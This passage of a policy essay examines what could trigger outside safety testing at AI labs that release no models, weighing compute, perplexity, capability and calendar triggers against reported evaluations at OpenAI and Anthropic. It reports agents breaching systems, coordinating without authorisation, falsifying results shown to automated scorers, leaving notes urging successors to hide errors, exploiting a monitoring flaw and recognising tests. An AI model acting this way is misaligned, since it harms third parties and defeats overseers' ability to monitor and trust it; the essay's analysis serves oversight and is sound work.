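The objection to outside testers is harder to answer, because each one brings more people and computers into contact with the model, and the lab could lose its research advantage through a leak. The 2026 incidents suggest that outside testing can also endanger third parties. All of Anthropic's incidents involved the test environment of an outside partner, Irregular, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open. UK AISI, a government tester, also reported that agents in cyber tests had taken unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

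But keeping outsiders away would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during OpenAI's own tests. A lab that measures its model's hacking ability runs some of this risk whether or not a government is involved. The incidents are a good reason to isolate test environments properly and to refuse a tester that cannot do so.

The remaining objection is that if a lab's early models are weak, testing them wastes the institute's money and the lab's time. Fast development and expensive compute already strain evaluators, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), and CAISI's budget is small.

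This argument is persuasive for models well below the frontier, but the 2026 incidents involved larger ones. OpenAI's main model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Early checks could also have helped, because the first signs of trouble at OpenAI appeared during training in May, about two months before the breach.

A short visit by outside testers might easily have missed them. Anthropic's six bad runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500. If an institute had done 1,000 similar runs, its chance of seeing at least one breach would have been

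1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4%

The calculation treats the runs as independent, which is doubtful because four of the six affected the same organisation. But it suggests that an institute looking for this kind of behaviour should ask for the lab's own records as well as running new tests.

### How much do these incidents reveal about a small lab?

The incidents happened at two of the largest AI developers, and it would be a mistake to apply their rates to SSI. A company that does hundreds of thousands of runs has many more chances to see a rare failure than one that does a few thousand. The type of training also matters. OpenAI believes its agents' unauthorised cooperation came from training that taught agents to work together. A lab that never trains agents this way might never see the problem, and nobody outside SSI knows whether it trains agents at all.

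SSI has a small staff, but even 50 people can run thousands of agents if they have enough chips, and SSI has Nvidia's backing.

A small staff could make a security problem easier or harder to deal with. At OpenAI, one team saw some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know how significant that activity was. Information might reach leaders faster in a company of 50 people. But a small company probably has fewer staff to watch its systems, and even OpenAI took eight days from the start of the main intrusion to raise an alarm.

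The lack of reported incidents at SSI is not reassuring either, because a lab can have breaches without knowing it. Anthropic found its own only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, more than three months after the first breach.

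## What could replace release as the trigger for testing?

For labs that release no models, the best trigger would probably be a fixed schedule that applies to every company that spends heavily on AI research. Tests would come due even if a lab launched nothing, did no very large training runs, or misreported what its model could do. However, some tests would find nothing new, and a dangerous model could appear between tests. Other triggers, such as a capability score or the start of internal use, are more closely tied to when a model becomes dangerous, but most are hard for outsiders to observe. Whatever the trigger, whether a government could insist on a test would depend on its legal powers.

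### Training compute

The United States and the European Union have already used training compute to single out models for scrutiny. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the EU AI Act sets one of 10²⁵. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as a first filter because it takes little work to calculate and an outsider, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check it without learning the lab's methods. They consider it a crude proxy for risk, so they would use it to decide which models deserve a closer look, but generally not to decide which safeguards those models need.

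To do the check, an inspector needs to know how many chips the lab used, how fast they are, how long they ran and what share of their speed the training software achieved. That share is the utilisation, and it is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a lab has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a utilisation of 40 per cent. Together the chips perform

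20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

and they reach 10²⁶ FLOP after

10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁸) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 145 days.

A rule based on completed operations triggers testing after almost five months of training, while one based on planned operations can trigger it before training starts.

A lab could cheat by understating its utilisation. At a claimed 30 per cent, the same 145 days would appear to have produced only 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the threshold. If the lab rents its chips, the cloud company's logs could reveal this, but a lab that owns its chips keeps the logs itself.

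Better training methods are a bigger problem, because they let a lab stay under the compute threshold without cheating. Under the 6 × N × D rule, a method that reaches the same ability with a tenth of the data needs a tenth of the compute. The run would then take 10²⁵ FLOP, which the same 20,000 chips could finish in 14.5 days, or 2,000 chips in 145 days. The model would be just as capable, but the run would not set off a trigger at 10²⁶ FLOP.

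Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would cover this model, along with many weaker ones. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate the largest runs grow tenfold in about 20 months, so the lower threshold would also cover ordinary models that are 20 months behind the frontier. CAISI would have to sort through them on its small budget. The two runs would be equal in "effective compute", a measure that adjusts for better algorithms. But Heim and Koessler consider it much harder to measure, and an inspector would need to know the lab's secret method to calculate it.

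This weakness matters at SSI because Sutskever thinks AI is returning to an age of research. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, has needed so much compute and energy that regulators could track which companies were scaling up and roughly predict the next model's abilities from its inputs. Regulators would lose both advantages if Sutskever is right. An AI consultant told Globes that he expects SSI to concentrate on models that need little processing power, though he was guessing about a model that few people can have seen.

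Compute thresholds can also miss gains from the later stages of training. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because in 2024 fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to total compute. They also cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A lab that started from someone else's open model and did only the later stages could therefore improve it a lot while adding little to its own compute count. Laws use compute thresholds mainly because they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which recommends ways to make the thresholds more robust.

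### Fixed points within a training run

An institute could ask for a checkpoint at set points in a run, such as a quarter, half and three quarters of the planned compute. In the 145-day example, these points fall on about days 36, 72 and 109. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, similarly called for the company to test its own models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a run.

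The lab could copy the checkpoint to other machines and let the evaluators work there while training continued. During a two-week test, the model would complete another tenth of its training, so the results would be slightly out of date. Stopping the run instead would be expensive. If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, 20,000 idle chips cost about $10 million a week, as much as CAISI receives in a year.

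Tests during training might have caught the early signs of trouble at OpenAI. But evaluators might have to train an early checkpoint further to find out what it could do.

Outsiders can't know when a run reaches its halfway point unless the lab's engineers tell them or give them access to the training records. The engineers also choose what counts as halfway, because it depends on how much training they planned. A lab could extend the plan halfway through, or stop a run and continue from the last checkpoint under a new name. A small research lab might also have no main run, and could develop its best model through dozens of modest experiments without trying to avoid testing.

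### Perplexity and Pachocki's common limits

A lab could also set the points by how much the model has learned, whatever the plan for the run. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that could do this. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of n tokens,

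perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it, and the sum runs over all n tokens. Take a text of three tokens to which a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The average of −ln p is 1.39, and exp(1.39) is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would score 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

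OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number. Its scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and its newest models are below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of about 2.7. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki expects more major new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

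Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross an agreed limit until they can understand and monitor their models better. His proposed industry standard would set a first limit and the milestones developers must meet before exceeding it, according to Reuters in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a developer checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Labs would also agree on common tests and ways to check each other's safety claims, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. But Pachocki did not name the first limit or a starting date, according to do Rosario (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*.

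His limits are meant to hold back development, but a government could use the same number to trigger a test, for example by asking for a checkpoint whenever a model reached 0.70. This would catch the data-efficient model that fell below the compute threshold, if it predicted text equally well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a similar point from a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus. Tenobrus thinks perplexity is much better than compute alone, because greater efficiency seems to account for a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

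OpenAI's own figures show that log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a perplexity trigger might not have fired once in that time. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from models that reason at length before answering. Pachocki concedes that reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A lab that wanted to avoid a test could stop pretraining just short of the limit and get the rest of its gains afterwards.

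Scores from different labs are also hard to compare, because labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a 12-byte text a total probability of 1/64. One model splits the text into three tokens and has a perplexity of 4, the cube root of 64. The other splits it into four tokens and has a perplexity of about 2.8, the fourth root, so it appears much better even though its predictions are equally good. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests that labs might need to report bits per byte instead. A probability of 1/64 corresponds to 6 bits, so both models would score 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5 bits per byte.

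Labs would also need a shared test text. OpenAI measures perplexity on held-out data from its internal codebase, which it is unlikely to share with every rival. Microsoft used this data with OpenAI's permission and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. A testing institute would need its own secret text, which it could run through a lab's checkpoint. It would then have to interpret the result. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Google DeepMind researchers' objection that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

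Nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model can reach. Some of any text is unpredictable, so progress in perplexity will appear to slow near that limit, even if small improvements there bring large gains in ability. An institute that triggered tests at evenly spaced perplexity scores could miss the most important gains.

### Capability scores

A capability score comes closer to measuring what a government wants to know, such as whether a model can break into a power company's network. The June order already uses one for cyber capabilities. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to direct CAISI to define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to the risks in question, and to keep the definition up to date.

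A trigger based on a model's capability score requires an earlier test to find that score. Heim and Koessler start with compute for this reason. They accept that capability evaluations track risk more closely, but evaluations take more work and come later. In practice, the lab would usually run the first test itself and contact the institute if the model passed the threshold.

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, suggest an earlier trigger based on "precursory capabilities", simpler skills without which a more dangerous action is impossible. In their example, a thief who wants to steal a vault's contents might need to find the vault, enter the building and open the lock. Someone who can't do the first two poses little danger, however good they are with locks. For a cyberattack, the corresponding skills might be finding a flaw in a program, writing code that exploits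 it and moving from one machine to the next without help. Pistillo and Stix arrange such skills in zones along a causal path that ends at the dangerous capability. A company could share information as its model entered each zone, and a government could ask for a test two or three zones before the end.

This method works well if models acquire the skills one after another. If a model gained several between two tests, evaluators would have much less warning, and the sudden progress that Pachocki describes in mathematics suggests this can happen. The method also requires evaluators to know in advance which skills lead to which dangers.

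A lab can keep a model's score low by giving it too little time, withholding useful tools or stopping after a few attempts. It can also train the model to do poorly on the known test while leaving most of the underlying skill in place. A model might also hide an ability without the lab's help. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating them, which would make a low score less reassuring. A lab that releases no models would also have no customers to later discover abilities the tests missed.

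### The start of internal use

For a lab without customers, the closest equivalent to a launch is the first day a model does real work inside the company. Pachocki wants common standards for testing models before their first use, according to Free Press Journal.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, reports that METR estimated the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October 2026, and that the company's use of AI to automate research was probably the main cause. METR was unsure of the figure and gave a range from a 30 per cent speed-up to a tripling. The central estimate matches the doubling Stix and colleagues assumed in their calculation.

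It is hard to define when internal use starts. An engineer who asks a checkpoint a few questions is using it in some sense, but a rule that counted this would trigger testing every day. A more practical rule might require testing when the model is first allowed to change the company's code, run for more than an hour without supervision, or help train another model. Each of these events would appear in the lab's access records, but outsiders would not see them, so an institute would depend on a report from the lab or a former employee.

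If using a model triggered testing, a lab could delay the trigger by calling the work an experiment. A rule limited to productive work also might not have covered the three sets of incidents in 2026, which all happened during tests or training. The definition of use would have to include any run in which the model acts as an agent and could reach a real network, even by mistake.

### The developer's research spending

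A government could first choose which companies to test, then consider their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers, regardless of the particular models or their uses. Ball later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but the paper is not government policy.

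Research spending could be used to identify large developers. It includes failed experiments as well as the final run, which matters for a lab searching for better methods. At $3 per chip-hour, the 145-day run costs about $210 million, and the data-efficient version costs $21 million. But the lab may have spent several hundred million dollars finding the efficient method. A spending threshold of, say, $300 million a year could cover such a lab even if each of its runs was small.

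SSI would be a likely candidate for a trigger based on spending, although nobody outside the company knows how much of its investors' money it has spent. The definition of spending would matter, because Globes expects SSI to return Nvidia's investment by buying its processors, and a rule that counted only wages would miss those purchases. Even if SSI paid each of its roughly 50 employees $2 million a year, its wage bill would be only $100 million.

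A company's accountants are the first to know how much it has spent. A tax authority may see part of the figure, but a private company can usually keep it from the public. Unless the law used budgets, a spending threshold would normally trigger testing only after the financial year ended, so a lab might work for a year before anyone noticed that it had passed the threshold. It could also stay under the threshold by dividing its spending among related companies or taking free computing time from an investor. To prevent this, the law would have to count affiliates' spending together and assign a value to donated computing time.

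Even a cooperative company may object to showing how it divides its resources. Kahn reports that METR was not allowed to assess how much computing Anthropic devoted to making models more capable and how much to making them safer. A spending trigger would require companies to disclose only the total, which is less than METR wanted.

The total identifies a company but doesn't say when to test it. The rule would still need a date or an event.

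### The calendar

The simplest trigger is a recurring date, such as every six months. The institute and the lab both know the date in advance, and the lab cannot avoid it by withholding a model from release. Anthropic's 2023 policy also called for evaluations at least every three months, to detect improvements that did not come from a larger training run.

The institute would see nothing between visits. A lab with the data-efficient method could start a run the day after a visit, finish it in 14.5 days and use the model for about five and a half months before the evaluators returned. Faster research also means more progress between visits. If the pace doubles, as METR estimated at Anthropic, six months bring as much progress as a year did before. Across METR's range, six months bring as much as roughly 8 to 18 months did.

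More frequent visits would shorten the gap but use more of the institute's staff, and evaluators would often find no new model. A lab could also show them an older checkpoint and withhold its best one. An institute could reduce this risk by asking for a list of all checkpoints and choosing which to test, or by visiting at short notice. Both options require a lot of trust from a lab that worries about leaks.

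Evaluators who worked inside the company permanently would make dates less important, because they could notice new checkpoints and internal uses as these appeared. OpenAI has said it will allow some form of this, according to thezvi. But METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that a company may still decide what embedded evaluators can examine and publish.

### What would a test certify if the model kept learning?

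All of these triggers become harder to use if a model never reaches a final version. According to unconfirmed reports, SSI's model updates its weights as it reads. If so, it would never have a final version.

If a model keeps learning, a lab could still save a copy just before a test and switch off learning in that copy. Strictly speaking, the results would be out of date after the working model's next update, but one update would rarely matter much. It would be useful to estimate how much the model can learn before the old results become misleading.

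Suppose a copy of a model succeeds at 20 per cent of an institute's hacking tasks, and the institute considers 40 per cent dangerous. Further tests show that the score rises by 4 percentage points for every billion tokens the model reads. If this rate holds, the result lapses after 5 billion tokens. A single copy that reads 10 million tokens a day takes 500 days to read that many. But if 1,000 copies read different documents at that rate and pool what they learn, they read 10 billion tokens a day, and the result lapses in half a day. These numbers are invented and real learning might not be so steady, but an institute that sets an expiry date needs to account for how much the model reads as well as how many days pass.

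The content of what a model reads matters too, since a model that reads security manuals may become dangerous sooner than one that reads novels. An institute could make several copies of the model, give each different documents to read and then test them again. It could then certify that the model stayed below the dangerous level after reading a given amount of specific kinds of material. This would be much more useful than a result for one frozen copy, although it wouldn't cover material that nobody had tried.

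The evaluators should also test the safeguards again. Globes writes that earlier attempts to train models while they were in use led to uncontrolled loss of information or safety restraints. Experts it quotes believe SSI has solved this, but they offered no test results.

If a model keeps learning during a test, working through a hundred hacking tasks may make it better at hacking. Evaluators would have to go back to a saved copy after each task to avoid training the model they are testing. Perplexity scores have the same problem, because a model that learns from the first half of a text will probably predict the second half better. Two labs could report different scores for the same model because one had switched the learning off.

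A compute threshold would help little here. Learning from a token takes about six operations per weight under the earlier rule of thumb, so a model with 100 billion weights that learned from 10 billion tokens a day would use 6 × 10²¹ FLOP daily. It would take about 46 years to accumulate 10²⁶ FLOP, although its test results might be out of date within an afternoon. The start of internal use would trigger only one test, on the first day. A fixed testing schedule would keep working, particularly if the lab also had to report when the model had learned from a set number of tokens since its last test.

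### A combined rule for a lab like SSI

A government could combine several triggers to offset the weaknesses of each. The rule could cover companies based on their annual research spending, and the institute could visit each one every six months. Companies would also report when they began using a new model internally or when a model that keeps learning had processed a set amount of data, and the institute could then visit earlier. If five SSI employees spent two weeks on each of two visits a year, that would use less than 1 per cent of the working time of a staff of 50. The company would probably worry more about confidentiality than about staff time.

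| Trigger | Who can observe it | When it would fire at a no-release lab | How the lab could miss or avoid it | If the model keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The lab; a cloud company if the lab rents its chips | Before a large run if the rule counts plans, otherwise late in the run | More efficient methods, understated utilisation, work on an existing model | Rises too slowly to help |
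| Fixed points in a run | The lab's engineers | Several times during training | Changed plans, restarted runs, many small experiments | No planned end from which to count |
| Perplexity level | The lab; an institute with its own test text and access to a checkpoint | During pretraining | Gains after pretraining, different tokens or test data | Score depends on whether learning is on |
| Capability score | Whoever runs the test, usually the lab first | After a model shows the chosen skill | Weak testing, a model that hides its ability | Needs repeated tests from a saved copy |
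| Start of internal use | The lab's staff | When the model starts real work | Calling the work a test or experiment | Fires once, then misses later changes |
| Research spending | The lab's accountants; partly a tax authority | Usually after the financial year ends | Spending through affiliates, donated chips | Still identifies the company, but sets no test date |
| Calendar | Everyone | On every set date | New models between visits, an older checkpoint on the day | Keeps working if visits are frequent enough |

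## What have tests of unreleased models shown?

Outside testers have examined models that their developers had not released, as well as records from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. They found that some models had strong hacking abilities and that one company's monitoring had flaws. But the developers agreed to each test and usually set much of its scope. Unlike a lab such as SSI, the developers named in these cases had also released other models.

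### Tests that did not wait for a launch

OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), though those tests were preparation for a launch. By May 2026 CAISI had gone at least slightly further by testing models that, in NIST's words, "remain unreleased". NIST did not say what those tests found.

In February and March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited chains of thought, and told METR how its staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of launches, so a company that releases no models could take part on the same basis.

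METR concluded that the companies' own AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against attempts to shut it down. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

The companies could not veto the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started and dropped out. Companies could also remove non-public information, and METR mentioned these removals only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected some of its decisions.

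METR has still published unfavourable findings. In May, after seeing non-public material, it found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion that there was very little catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research and development (METR, 2026).

This work has not produced a common timetable for testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers may bring in outside assessors at the "times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". That would allow a test during training, but it leaves the decision to the developer.

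### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show how quickly a test result can go out of date. The institute used "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that runs from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial equipment.

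The institute later received a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The institute pointed out that a large jump in ability can happen without a new model release.

Ten attempts are few, so luck could explain part of the difference. The two checkpoints had nine successes in 20 attempts between them. If they were equally capable, the chance that the older one would get three or fewer of those nine is

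P = Σ C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) ÷ C(20, 9) ≈ 0.18, summed over k = 0 to 3

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A chance of 18 per cent is too high to rule out luck on this simulation alone. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also distinguishes an "early" internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview from a much stronger "April" version. Anthropic gave the April version to participants in Project Glasswing, its programme of restricted access to the model. Some published benchmark results came from the early version, which was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. People who reasonably concluded from those results that Mythos Preview was unexceptional were judging the weaker version.

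Epoch AI's account implies that the newer checkpoint the institute tested was the April version. If so, the institute's first result understated the ability of the model that Anthropic's partners received. An institute that tests only once should at least say which checkpoint it tested, and it needs a way to learn about later ones. Anthropic supplied the newer checkpoint, but a lab that releases nothing could keep improving its model without anyone outside the lab knowing.

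Neither round shows that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company. The institute told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The simulations had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

### Inside OpenAI in July and August 2026

OpenAI gave outside researchers access for two exercises that summer. In the first, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes, or whether the breach was part of a wider pattern.

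Wijk and colleagues initially had two days at OpenAI's offices. The data had gaps, so OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They first worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. OpenAI later gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the unsanctioned message board. They already had some of these.

The investigators then checked whether the set was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. Testers at other companies could use the same method to check whether a company has left out important records.

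The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. They interviewed nine researchers and could request data, but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. There was far too much material to read in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

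METR and Redwood took no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the two organizations could tell readers whether anything important was missing. In the published version, for example, they note that OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

The second exercise, from 21 July to 11 August, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. Both worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood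 had not verified this.

The second pair of researchers had closer access to OpenAI's systems but could tell the public less. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but only a broad summary was made public, and OpenAI could remove sensitive information from it. This time, the researchers could not independently disclose anything it removed.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced a first group from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI chose the organisations and agreed a separate scope with each. It also linked the programme to its promises under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety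 agreement with four firms*.

Apollo will send six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. They may query checkpoints from the middle of training and read relevant code, data and reasoning traces, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property, or if sharing it is technically infeasible, but has agreed not to withhold anything just because it looks bad.

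METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a broader survey. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce has six weeks to check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It will not be able to publish results about internal-only models, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This rule affects only part of the work at OpenAI, but it would keep all results private at a lab that releases no models, because all of that lab's models are internal.

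Apollo will publish two reports. It can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

The assessors' access is much narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

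Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argued that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. thezvi also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. These are serious gaps, but the projects cover checkpoints and training records that a normal pre-launch test might never include.

Less is known about Anthropic's programme. In early December, thezvi noted a second essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about legislation and the steps his company had already taken. It is unclear whether any evaluators at Anthropic have full employee access.

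### What an early test needs

Most outside testers can only query a model through prompts. With access to the weights, they could calculate how small changes to a prompt alter the chance of a harmful answer, instead of trying prompts one by one. They could also study its internal activity or train the model further. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need this kind of access, as well as information about how the developer built the model.

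The OpenAI exercises strengthen the case for the second kind of information. The monitoring flaw was in the software around the models, so testers who could only send prompts would have struggled to find it. The Hugging Face investigators learned a lot about a model from its transcripts, even though they could not query it. But query access may be enough to test whether a model can break into a network, if the testers get plenty of attempts.

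Testers also need a version of the model without safeguards, which developers often give CAISI. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, and access to the raw chain of thought. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

A secure test environment matters more when safeguards are removed. OpenAI reported that its models reached the public internet during cyber tests by two outside partners, under conditions that included reduced safeguards. An institute that visits a small lab should be able to supply its own secure environment, because the lab may never have built one.

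A checkpoint from early in training can be hard to test because it may not follow instructions. After pretraining, a language model is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If an evaluator asks it to attack a server, it may add more instructions to the request or write an imaginary forum discussion about it. Evaluators can put worked examples in the prompt or train the model further to follow instructions. Further training requires either the weights or the lab's help, and if it goes badly, a capable model may still look weak.

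Even a finished model may need a lot of setup before a test can measure what it can do. Many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). An agent also needs a harness, the software that lets it run commands and see the results. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its own harness for the June evaluation.

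The number of attempts matters too. If a model finishes an attack 30 per cent of the time, as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint did, a tester who tries once has a 70 per cent chance of seeing it fail. Over ten attempts, the chance of seeing no success at all falls to

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%

Testers also have to give the model enough tokens on each attempt to show what it can do. When UK AISI compares models over time, it limits them to 2.5 million tokens per task, which it says understates their abilities. In its attack simulations it allows up to 100 million, and performance was still improving at that limit. A poor result under a low limit is therefore weak evidence of what the lab's own staff could get the model to do.

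The most difficult problem is a model that recognises a test. According to UA.News, earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they recognise one. In the Hugging Face case, many agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts, and some developed ways to falsify the results shown there. Wijk and colleagues found such falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The cases they noticed were small trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

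The agents did not seem to try to change their chains of thought, so the investigators could still read their plans. This is a good reason to ask for raw reasoning as well as a log of actions, though a future model might learn to disguise both.

Flawed tasks can also cause misleading behaviour. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the targets in ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark in the Hugging Face case, can't be attacked in the required way, its creators estimate. Many agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Even in METR's ordinary evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Evaluators need to know which tasks are possible and decide in advance how to score cheating.

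Records from training can reveal behaviour that later tests miss. UA.News reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, had begun leaving notes that advised later versions to hide errors from users. An evaluator who tested only the finished model might never have seen these notes.

### What carries over to a lab like SSI

The hacking tests would be the easiest to reuse. UK AISI could run the same simulations on an SSI model if the model could follow instructions and use a computer. The institute could compare the results with those of Mythos Preview, so it wouldn't need an earlier SSI model. If SSI's model works very differently from a language model, the institute would first have to build a harness for it, probably with help from SSI's engineers.

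A broader review like METR's would be harder at SSI. In its assessment of the four companies, METR could also draw on tests of their public models and on system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. SSI has published neither a model nor a system card, so almost everything the evaluators knew would come from the company. That would make checks like the one on the 100 random messages more important.

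It would also take up a larger share of the lab's staff. The Hugging Face investigators interviewed nine researchers, a number equal to almost a fifth of SSI's workforce. OpenAI has a manager responsible for outside assurance and years of experience with visiting testers, but a planned two-day investigation there still grew to six days. A lab without such experience could run a short trial on an old checkpoint before the main test to find out what is missing.

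OpenAI could not provide timestamps for individual agent actions within the time and computing power available, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. A small lab could prepare with little effort by recording these timestamps from the beginning and keeping a dated list of its checkpoints.

OpenAI's monitoring review needed only two visitors for three weeks. They were always escorted and worked on the company's devices, an arrangement that would suit a small testing institute well. The Straits Times reports that AI companies still worry that embedded evaluators could take ideas to a rival.

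A lab that releases no models would probably want to keep most results private, and might not want people to know it has a model. If the lab agreed to limited publication, the institute could announce that it had tested a particular checkpoint, name the dangers it had looked for and state whether the lab had withheld anything important.

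## Can the Defense Production Act compel a lab to give access?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) probably lets the US government compel a lab to report what it is training, whether or not the lab plans a release. It is doubtful that officials could use the Act to test the model themselves, and even more doubtful that they could demand the weights. The Act still matters because its main powers do not require the developer's agreement, which every outside test described so far needed.

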